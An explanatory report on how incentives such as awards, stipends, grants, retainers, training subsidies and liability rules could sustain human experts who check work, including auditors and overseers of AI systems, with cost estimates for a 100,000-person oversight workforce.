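In *The Demotivating Effect (and Unintended Message) of Awards*, Robinson, Gallus and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 15,329 US students to different kinds of attendance award. Some students learned in advance that they could earn an award for perfect attendance. On average, this did not improve their attendance, and it fell once the offer ended. Others received a surprise award for past attendance and then missed more school. Edutopia reports that their absences rose 8 percent over the following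 month.

Robinson and colleagues found a likely explanation in survey experiments. Students took the award to mean that perfect attendance was neither normal nor expected, and that they had already done more than their share. Some apparently felt entitled to a day off.

One company publicly recognized employees who had no unexcused absences or lateness in the past month and entered them in a drawing for a $75 gift card. According to a study quoted in Roberto (2013), *The dark side of employee awards*, workers who were already punctual or productive became 6 to 8 percent less productive, and others called in sick to stay eligible.

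Employers and professions treat careful checking, like attendance, as part of the job. A hospital that gives radiologists certificates for reading every flagged scan may therefore suggest that reading them all is optional. An award for finding an error that everyone else missed seems safer, since that isn't routine. But it rewards the exciting part of the work, and most of the shortage is likely to be in the routine part.

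### What a prize does to a field

The Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, goes to at most four people every four years, none much older than 40. Borjas and Doran, in *Prizes and Productivity*, compared the winners with similarly accomplished mathematicians who had been in contention. The two groups published at similar rates until the award. Afterward the winners published less and began to study unfamiliar topics.

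A medal may be good for mathematics, since the winner is free to spend five years on a risky problem. It would be less useful for oversight if the best experts in a subject stopped working on it after winning an award. A medal may also remove a motive to work, because the winner has little left to compete for.

The John Bates Clark Medal, which honors an American economist under 40, is a counterexample. *Academic Honors and Performance* (Chan, Frey and colleagues, 2014) found that winners went on to publish more and receive more citations than comparable economists. Clark medalists may differ from Fields medalists in that they can still win a Nobel Prize.

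The effect of prestige is harder to isolate when a prize includes steady funding. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute appoints biomedical researchers for several years and tolerates early failure. In *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso found that its appointees produced far more high-impact papers than similar scientists on ordinary government grants. But the appointment brings money and freedom as well as prestige. In *Matthew: Effect or Fable?* (2014), Azoulay, Stuart and Wang tried to isolate the effect of prestige by looking at papers the appointees had published before their appointment. Those papers gained only a few extra citations, and only for a short time.

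Prizes can also change what other people work on. Jin, Ma and Uzzi (2021), in *Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics*, compared topics whose researchers had won a prize with similar topics without a prizewinner. In the five to ten years after the prize, the prizewinning topics produced 40 percent more papers and attracted 37 percent more newcomers. Prize committees may just be good at picking topics that would have grown anyway, and matching topics on their past growth can't fully rule that out.

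Even if prizes caused all of this growth, most of the newcomers had presumably already trained as scientists. A prize for auditing AI systems could therefore draw good statisticians and programmers into auditing fairly quickly, while leaving the total number of statisticians and programmers about the same. If experts are scarce because too few people train, this mostly shifts the shortage to the fields they leave.

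### Does checking earn any standing?

Programming forums have the most developed system for publicly crediting volunteer experts. On Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions, each upvote on an answer adds 10 points to its author's public reputation score, and higher scores unlock privileges such as editing other people's posts.

*Good Question!* (Wachs, Röseler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on 22,856 people who had just posted a question on a question-and-answer site in 2022. Some of their questions, chosen at random, received one or two anonymous upvotes. Within four weeks, 18.4 percent of the people who got upvotes had answered someone else's question, compared with 16.3 percent of the rest, or one additional person for every 48 who received upvotes. A second upvote had no additional effect. Part of the effect came from the site's ranking system, because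 an upvoted question becomes more visible and is more likely to get an answer, which seems to make people want to help others.

For *Encouraging Online Knowledge Contributions*, Jiang (2025) gave upvotes to answers between August 2023 and January 2024. ChatGPT was already popular by then, and Stack Overflow had closed its job board, so a career motive was less likely. One upvote made people about 15 percent more likely to post another answer. Downvoting is a crude form of checking, and the upvote also made people about 20 percent more likely to downvote at least one post, but total downvotes rose by only 2 percent.

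Jiang estimates that without social motives, the share of people contributing would fall to 26 percent of its normal level, while without the privileges it would fall only to 84 percent. The model's social motives include altruism and the pleasure of helping as well as reputation, so the estimate doesn't show how much people value status itself. Citing earlier research, Jiang notes that contributions drop after people reach a rank they were working toward, much as the Fields medalists' output did.

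Activity on Stack Overflow fell sharply after ChatGPT's release, even though the site still had points and badges. Reddit's programming groups, whose members have stronger social ties according to Wachs and colleagues, had no comparable drop. Small signs of approval can get a bit more work from the people who stay, but they didn't prevent Stack Overflow's decline.

The site also gives more credit for producing answers than for judging them. Voters earn no reputation, and they lose a point for downvoting an answer. Academia has a similar bias. Makel, Plucker and Hegarty (2012) estimated that only about 1 percent of psychology papers since 1900 were replications, which repeat an earlier study to see whether its result holds. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021) found that after a study failed to replicate, only 12 percent of later citations to it mentioned the failure.

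Reviewers, who usually stay anonymous, have even less to show for their work. Publons, a website founded in 2012, tried to change this by letting researchers display a verified record of their reviews. Readers could see how many reviews someone had written but could tell little about their quality. Reputation did make tenured economists referee faster once a journal published their review times. A journal can easily publish those times, but it seldom learns which of its reviewers missed an error.

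### Japan's Living National Treasures

Some governments honor skill directly. Japan gives the title popularly known as Living National Treasure to masters of traditional arts and crafts such as pottery, weaving, swordmaking and Noh theater. Each receives 2 million yen a year, about $13,000 at 150 yen to the dollar, to keep up the skill and train successors.

The stipend is less than half of an average Japanese salary, and the budget covers only about 116 people at a time, or roughly one for every million people in the country. The program costs about 232 million yen ($1.5 million) a year. Paying the same stipend to 100,000 experts, the number guessed earlier based on 20 for each specialty, would cost $1.3 billion a year.

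The title comes late in life, after decades of work that somebody else paid for. Potters and actors earn their income from pots and tickets, and the title presumably raises the prices. Such an honor can help keep a rare skill alive in a few workshops, where one master with three or four apprentices may be enough. But an apprentice who starts at 20 still needs an income for perhaps 40 years before having any chance of the title.

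## What would it take to pay or honor expertise directly?

Most honors come too late and most fees are too small to support someone through years of training, but salaries, grants and subsidized apprenticeships could. Companies and governments already pay for some expert checking this way, mainly in software. In medicine and nuclear power, people have long been paid to train or keep in practice.

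### Paying for the work

In March 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026), a nonprofit that hosts Linux and many other projects, announced $12.5 million in grants for open-source security. The money came from Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. Two of the foundation's programs manage the money and plan to help maintainers sort through AI-generated reports.

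The $12.5 million in grants would pay 83 engineers for one year at $150,000 each. One of the programs aims to reach hundreds of thousands of projects, and the same sum spread over 200,000 of them comes to about $62 each. Shared tools let the money help more projects, since software that spots duplicate reports can serve all of them. But Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading maintainer of the Linux kernel, warned in the grant announcement that grants alone would not solve the problem.

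Far more money is available where there are paying customers. *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (Poireault, 2026) describes Lightwell, which IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat launched in May with $5 billion, 400 times the March grants, to protect the package versions that Red Hat's business customers use. The US government's Gold Eagle program, launched in July, will coordinate reports and repairs for open-source software and critical infrastructure. The White House says the program relies on existing federal resources, so it may not add many people.

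Akrites, which the Linux Foundation and its partners launched in June, supplies labor as well as money. Each member must lend it one to ten engineers and pay a fee (Poireault, 2026, *Linux Foundation's Akrites to Go Live in September*). With about 20 founding members, that makes a shared team of 20 to 200 engineers, who take in vulnerability reports, remove duplicates, and work on fixes with maintainers. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, complained in May that duplicate reports from researchers using the same AI tools had made the kernel's private security list almost unmanageable.

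By August, Akrites had received thousands of reports, and its technical head estimated that 30 percent were duplicates. If there were 3,000 reports, 2,100 would be left to judge. At four hours each, they would take 8,400 hours, or about ten weeks for 20 engineers. The reports had arrived in two months, so a team of 20, the smallest possible, would fall slightly behind, while a team of 200 would have plenty of time to write fixes.

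Maintainers objected most to another part of the plan. The Linux Foundation announced that Akrites will become the "maintainer of last resort" for critical packages that have no active maintainer, and will publish fixes itself. On a security mailing list, the developer Eli Schwartz wrote that maintainers had lacked financial support for 20 years. Schwartz complained that instead of offering it now, the foundation would copy their projects and fix them without them.

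David A. Wheeler, who works at the foundation but does not speak for Akrites, replied that the last resort applies only where nobody is actively maintaining the package. Sebastian Pipping then asked how many weeks without a fix would make a maintainer inactive. The Akrites founders' open letter, *We All Depend on Open Source. We Will Defend It Together*, sets a stricter condition than Wheeler's, referring to a package with "no one maintaining it". A package whose volunteers ignore reports for a month, as curl's team did in July, clearly fails the letter's condition but might meet Wheeler's.

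Another participant, Jacob Bachmeyer, pointed out that complaints about slow maintenance had helped Jia Tan gain control of xz. Aaron Rainbolt defended the plan by citing cJSON, an unmaintained library in which AI has found many flaws. Its users will stay exposed unless somebody steps in. If a license protected a project's name, Akrites could publish the repaired version under a new name. This is a good argument for the plan when code is abandoned, though it barely applies to projects whose maintainers are exhausted but still there, which are probably the harder problem.

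In the same thread, Demi Marie Obenour doubted that all of those maintainers would accept pay. Companies want a guarantee that someone will fix a flaw within a set time. One person can't give it, because keeping somebody on call at every hour takes 168 hours a week, more than four full-time jobs. A hobbyist would have to become an employer to sign such a contract.

Germany pays maintainers with public money and asks for less in return. Its Sovereign Tech Fund, now part of the Sovereign Tech Agency, supports the upkeep of widely used open-source components. heise online's *More than funding* reports that shortly before the fund became an agency, it had received 500 applications for a total of €114 million and provided €23.5 million, about a fifth of that. Parliament's budget committee then approved almost €29 million for 2025, according to heise online's *Budget 2025*.

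In 2025 the Sovereign Tech Agency also began to pay individual maintainers directly (*The Sovereign Tech Fellowship*, 2025). This resembles the steady stipend that seems least likely to weaken people's own motives. But the pilot covered only six people. Of the more than 500 maintainers in the agency's 2024 survey, a third earned nothing from their work and another 30 percent earned too little to live on.

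OpenForum Europe's *EU Sovereign Tech Fund Public Support Letter v5* (2026) backs an EU fund of at least €350 million over seven years. That is at least €50 million a year, enough to pay about 500 maintainers €100,000 each if all of it went to salaries. Such a fund has to choose among projects, and a government can cut its budget in any year, so a maintainer might hesitate to leave a job for it.

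### Paying people to stay ready

Because incidents come in bursts, an organization needs more experts than its average workload requires, and it can keep the extra ones on retainer. *Biology Open*'s payments of £600 a quarter are a small example. The EU similarly pays private firms in advance for help that governments can call on in a cyberattack emergency. Unused hours can go toward testing systems before an attack.

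A retainer pays experts to be available, which is of little use if they have lost their skill. US nuclear rules therefore require a minimum amount of practice. As Gan and Gan describe, a reactor operator who works fewer than seven eight-hour shifts in a quarter must complete 40 hours under supervision before resuming the job. Every operator also takes a yearly operating test and practices specified emergencies. Airline pilots have a lighter requirement of three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft within 90 days.

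Seven eight-hour shifts a quarter come to 224 hours a year, about an eighth of a full-time job. If an overseer costs $150,000 for 1,800 hours, a reservist with that much practice would cost about $18,700 a year. That seems inexpensive, but a reservist in a field that AI has taken over would be paid to produce analyses nobody needs, whereas reactor operators practice by doing work the plant needs anyway. Reactor operators also tend to work far more than the minimum, so the rule is poor evidence that 224 hours would be enough for someone who spends the rest of the year on other work.

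Simulated cases could replace some of the lost work. Gan and Gan cite research in which medical trainees learned specific skills better from simulation with deliberate practice than from traditional clinical training. They caution that exercises may not cover the range of cases in routine work. An agency also has to check that the practice happens. In 2013 US aviation regulators encouraged airlines to have pilots fly manually more often, and three years later government auditors found that the regulators were poorly placed to determine how often pilots did so.

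### Paying for training

The largest precedent for publicly funded expert training may be the American medical residency. After medical school, new doctors spend several years treating patients under supervision, and the government pays hospitals part of the cost. Federal and state governments spent $16.3 billion on this in 2015, according to the US Government Accountability Office, or roughly $135,000 for each of about 120,000 residents.

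Residents get a steady supply of real cases and a senior colleague who corrects their mistakes, and future overseers would need both. But residents also do useful work for the hospital, and some economists argue that hospitals would train many of them without Medicare's subsidy. In 1997 Congress capped the number of residents that Medicare supports at most hospitals, and it has raised the cap only slightly since. Above all, residents put up with long hours because doctors earn well afterward, so a subsidized apprenticeship in auditing software would attract few people if it led to no job.

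A government could also subsidize junior posts in ordinary companies. Suppose a junior costs $80,000 a year and, now that AI agents do the routine work, adds only $30,000 to the firm's output. A subsidy of $50,000 would make the firm break even. If firms hired 100 juniors but would have hired 70 of them anyway, the subsidy would cost $5 million for 30 extra posts, or about $167,000 each. A firm might also have its juniors approve whatever the agent writes, so the government would have to require, as a condition of the subsidy, that juniors solve some problems without the agent.

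Catalini and colleagues want governments to widen access to simulated practice and to treat verification infrastructure and "ground truth", meaning reliable records of what the right answer was, as public goods. A collection of scans with confirmed diagnoses, for example, could help train and test radiologists everywhere, and test the AI tools they use. No single hospital has much reason to pay for all of those benefits. But a developer could also train a model on the published cases, and its score on them would then be a poor measure of its ability. Some of the collection would have to stay secret, and experts would have to keep adding new cases.

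### Making companies buy the checks

The law can create paid work for overseers without much public spending. Partnership on AI's *Demand and Incentives for External AI Assurance* identifies regulation, liability and market expectations as the sources of demand for independent checks. It finds that organizations still use such checks too little. Accounting is the obvious model for regulation. Companies with publicly traded shares must buy an annual audit. This requirement helps support a large profession, but it also gives them an incentive to buy the cheapest audit that satisfies the law.

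Liability gives a company a reason to care whether an audit is any good. But a company can't lose more than it has. If an AI system has a 1 percent chance each year of causing $10 billion in damage, and the company running it is worth $500 million, the expected damage is $100 million a year, while the company's expected loss is only $5 million. An audit that halves the risk would save the public about $50 million a year, and the company would pay at most $2.5 million for it.

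If the law made the company insure the whole $10 billion, the premium would be at least $100 million, and an insurer could offer a discount of up to $50 million for the audit. Catalini and colleagues have roughly this in mind when they recommend liability rules that cover extreme risks. But an insurer would need reliable audits to set the premium, so Partnership on AI doubts that insurance can do much to create the market for audits in the short term. It also notes that insurance mainly covers harms for which someone is legally liable.

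Even a modest share of liability might have some effect. In Gan and Gan's model, an organization spends nothing on keeping independent expertise unless it bears a minimum share of the harm from missed errors. When its automated checker is out of service a fifth of the time, that minimum is about 6 percent if the interruptions are short and about 3 percent if they are long. Just above the minimum, however, the organization keeps very little expertise.

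Britain is trying to build a profession that checks AI systems. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) promised £11 million for new assurance methods and a consortium to write a voluntary code of ethics, define the skills that assurance requires and prepare for a professional certificate or register. The government estimated that the industry contributed £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024 and could contribute £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to AI adoption come down. At 2024 output per worker, that would mean about 230,000 jobs. This is an optimistic forecast from a government promoting the industry, and many of the jobs would be in sales or management.

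### A salary and a title

Some expert bodies could pay less than private companies and make up part of the difference with prestige. The German fellowships already come close to this, since they give maintainers an income and a public title. In December 2025, the agency invited people to Berlin to meet the first fellows. A national audit institute could pay a decent salary, let its staff publish their findings under their own names, and give a few of them senior titles.

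If staff who could earn $200,000 elsewhere accepted $150,000, an institute with 1,000 of them would save $50 million a year. Stern's biologists took lower offers in order to publish, so it's plausible that experts would accept moderately lower pay. It's much less plausible for the top AI researchers, whose industry pay in 2021 was about five times what the best-paid academics earned. The title would also have to stay rare, so most of the staff would be working for the salary and because the job interested them. And a low salary is easiest to accept for people with savings or a well-paid partner, which could narrow the range of people who do the checking.

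### What would 100,000 overseers cost?

The following figures are an illustration, not a forecast. They assume 100,000 overseers, based on the earlier guess of 20 people in each of 5,000 specialties, at $150,000 each including benefits and equipment. They also assume that trainees cost as much as US medical residents did in 2015 and train for five years, and that 3.3 percent of overseers leave each year.

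| What the money buys | People | Yearly cost of each | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time overseers | 100,000 | $150,000 | $15 billion |
| Trainees to replace those who leave | 16,500 | $135,000 | $2.2 billion |
| Reservists who only keep in practice | 100,000 | $18,700 | $1.9 billion |

By Bloomberg's count in February 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend about $650 billion that year, mostly on data centers and other equipment for AI. The $15 billion is 2.3 percent of that. If the work needed senior doctors and security engineers at $300,000 each, the total would be $30 billion, still under 5 percent. The industry could afford either amount, but its data centers earn money, whereas most of the benefit from public overseers would go to other people.

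By the earlier estimates, 100,000 people could read every flagged transcript on Anthropic's main internal platform 160 times over, but reading all of its transcripts would take three to six times as many people. Money couldn't produce this many experts quickly, so in the first few years a program of this size would mostly hire people away from hospitals, universities and software companies, which need them for their own checks.

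### Who tests the overseers?

An agency with $15 billion would still have to decide whom to hire. The UK government found it hard to judge the quality of existing certificates in AI assurance, and no organization accredited by the national accreditation service issues any of them. It also cited a finding that up to 38 percent of AI governance tools may use measures that could themselves cause harm. It concluded that setting up a regulated professional body might be premature because there is no agreement yet on the skills the profession needs.

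Candidates could take the kind of test that Gan and Gan propose for existing staff, judging cases with known answers without help from AI. Examiners would have to repeat it regularly, as they do with reactor operators, because AI systems' errors change with each generation of models. But somebody must first choose the cases and settle disputed answers. Senior practitioners can do that in an established field such as radiology. In auditing AI agents, the first examiners would have to earn their authority by finding errors that others can confirm, much as the lattice panel could rely on its members' published work.

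Independence is harder to buy because the companies with the most money are often the ones that need checking. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft helped fund the March grants and also joined Akrites. Their involvement creates little conflict of interest when engineers repair a shared library, since the companies want it repaired as much as everyone else does, but the conflict would be serious if the same companies chose and paid the people who audit their models.

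After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, the US set up a board to inspect the auditors of public companies. Those companies must fund the board through a fee, so none of them can punish it by withholding money. But they still pay their own auditors. A similar fee on AI developers could pay for the audits as well as the inspections, with a public body assigning the auditors. The auditors would still need access to the AI systems. British assurance firms told the government that they often can't get the information they need, partly because clients want to protect commercial secrets.

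A paid post doesn't guarantee practice either. Overseers who approve an AI system's conclusions every day could slowly lose the ability to reach their own, as the colonoscopy doctors may have done. If each of the 100,000 worked without AI for 224 hours a year, the agency would need about 14,000 more people to do the same amount of checking, costing $2.1 billion. Some of that practice would have to be on real cases. A hospital could have a radiologist read a scan unaided and run the AI tool immediately afterward, so that the patient gets both opinions and the radiologist learns right away where the two readings differ.
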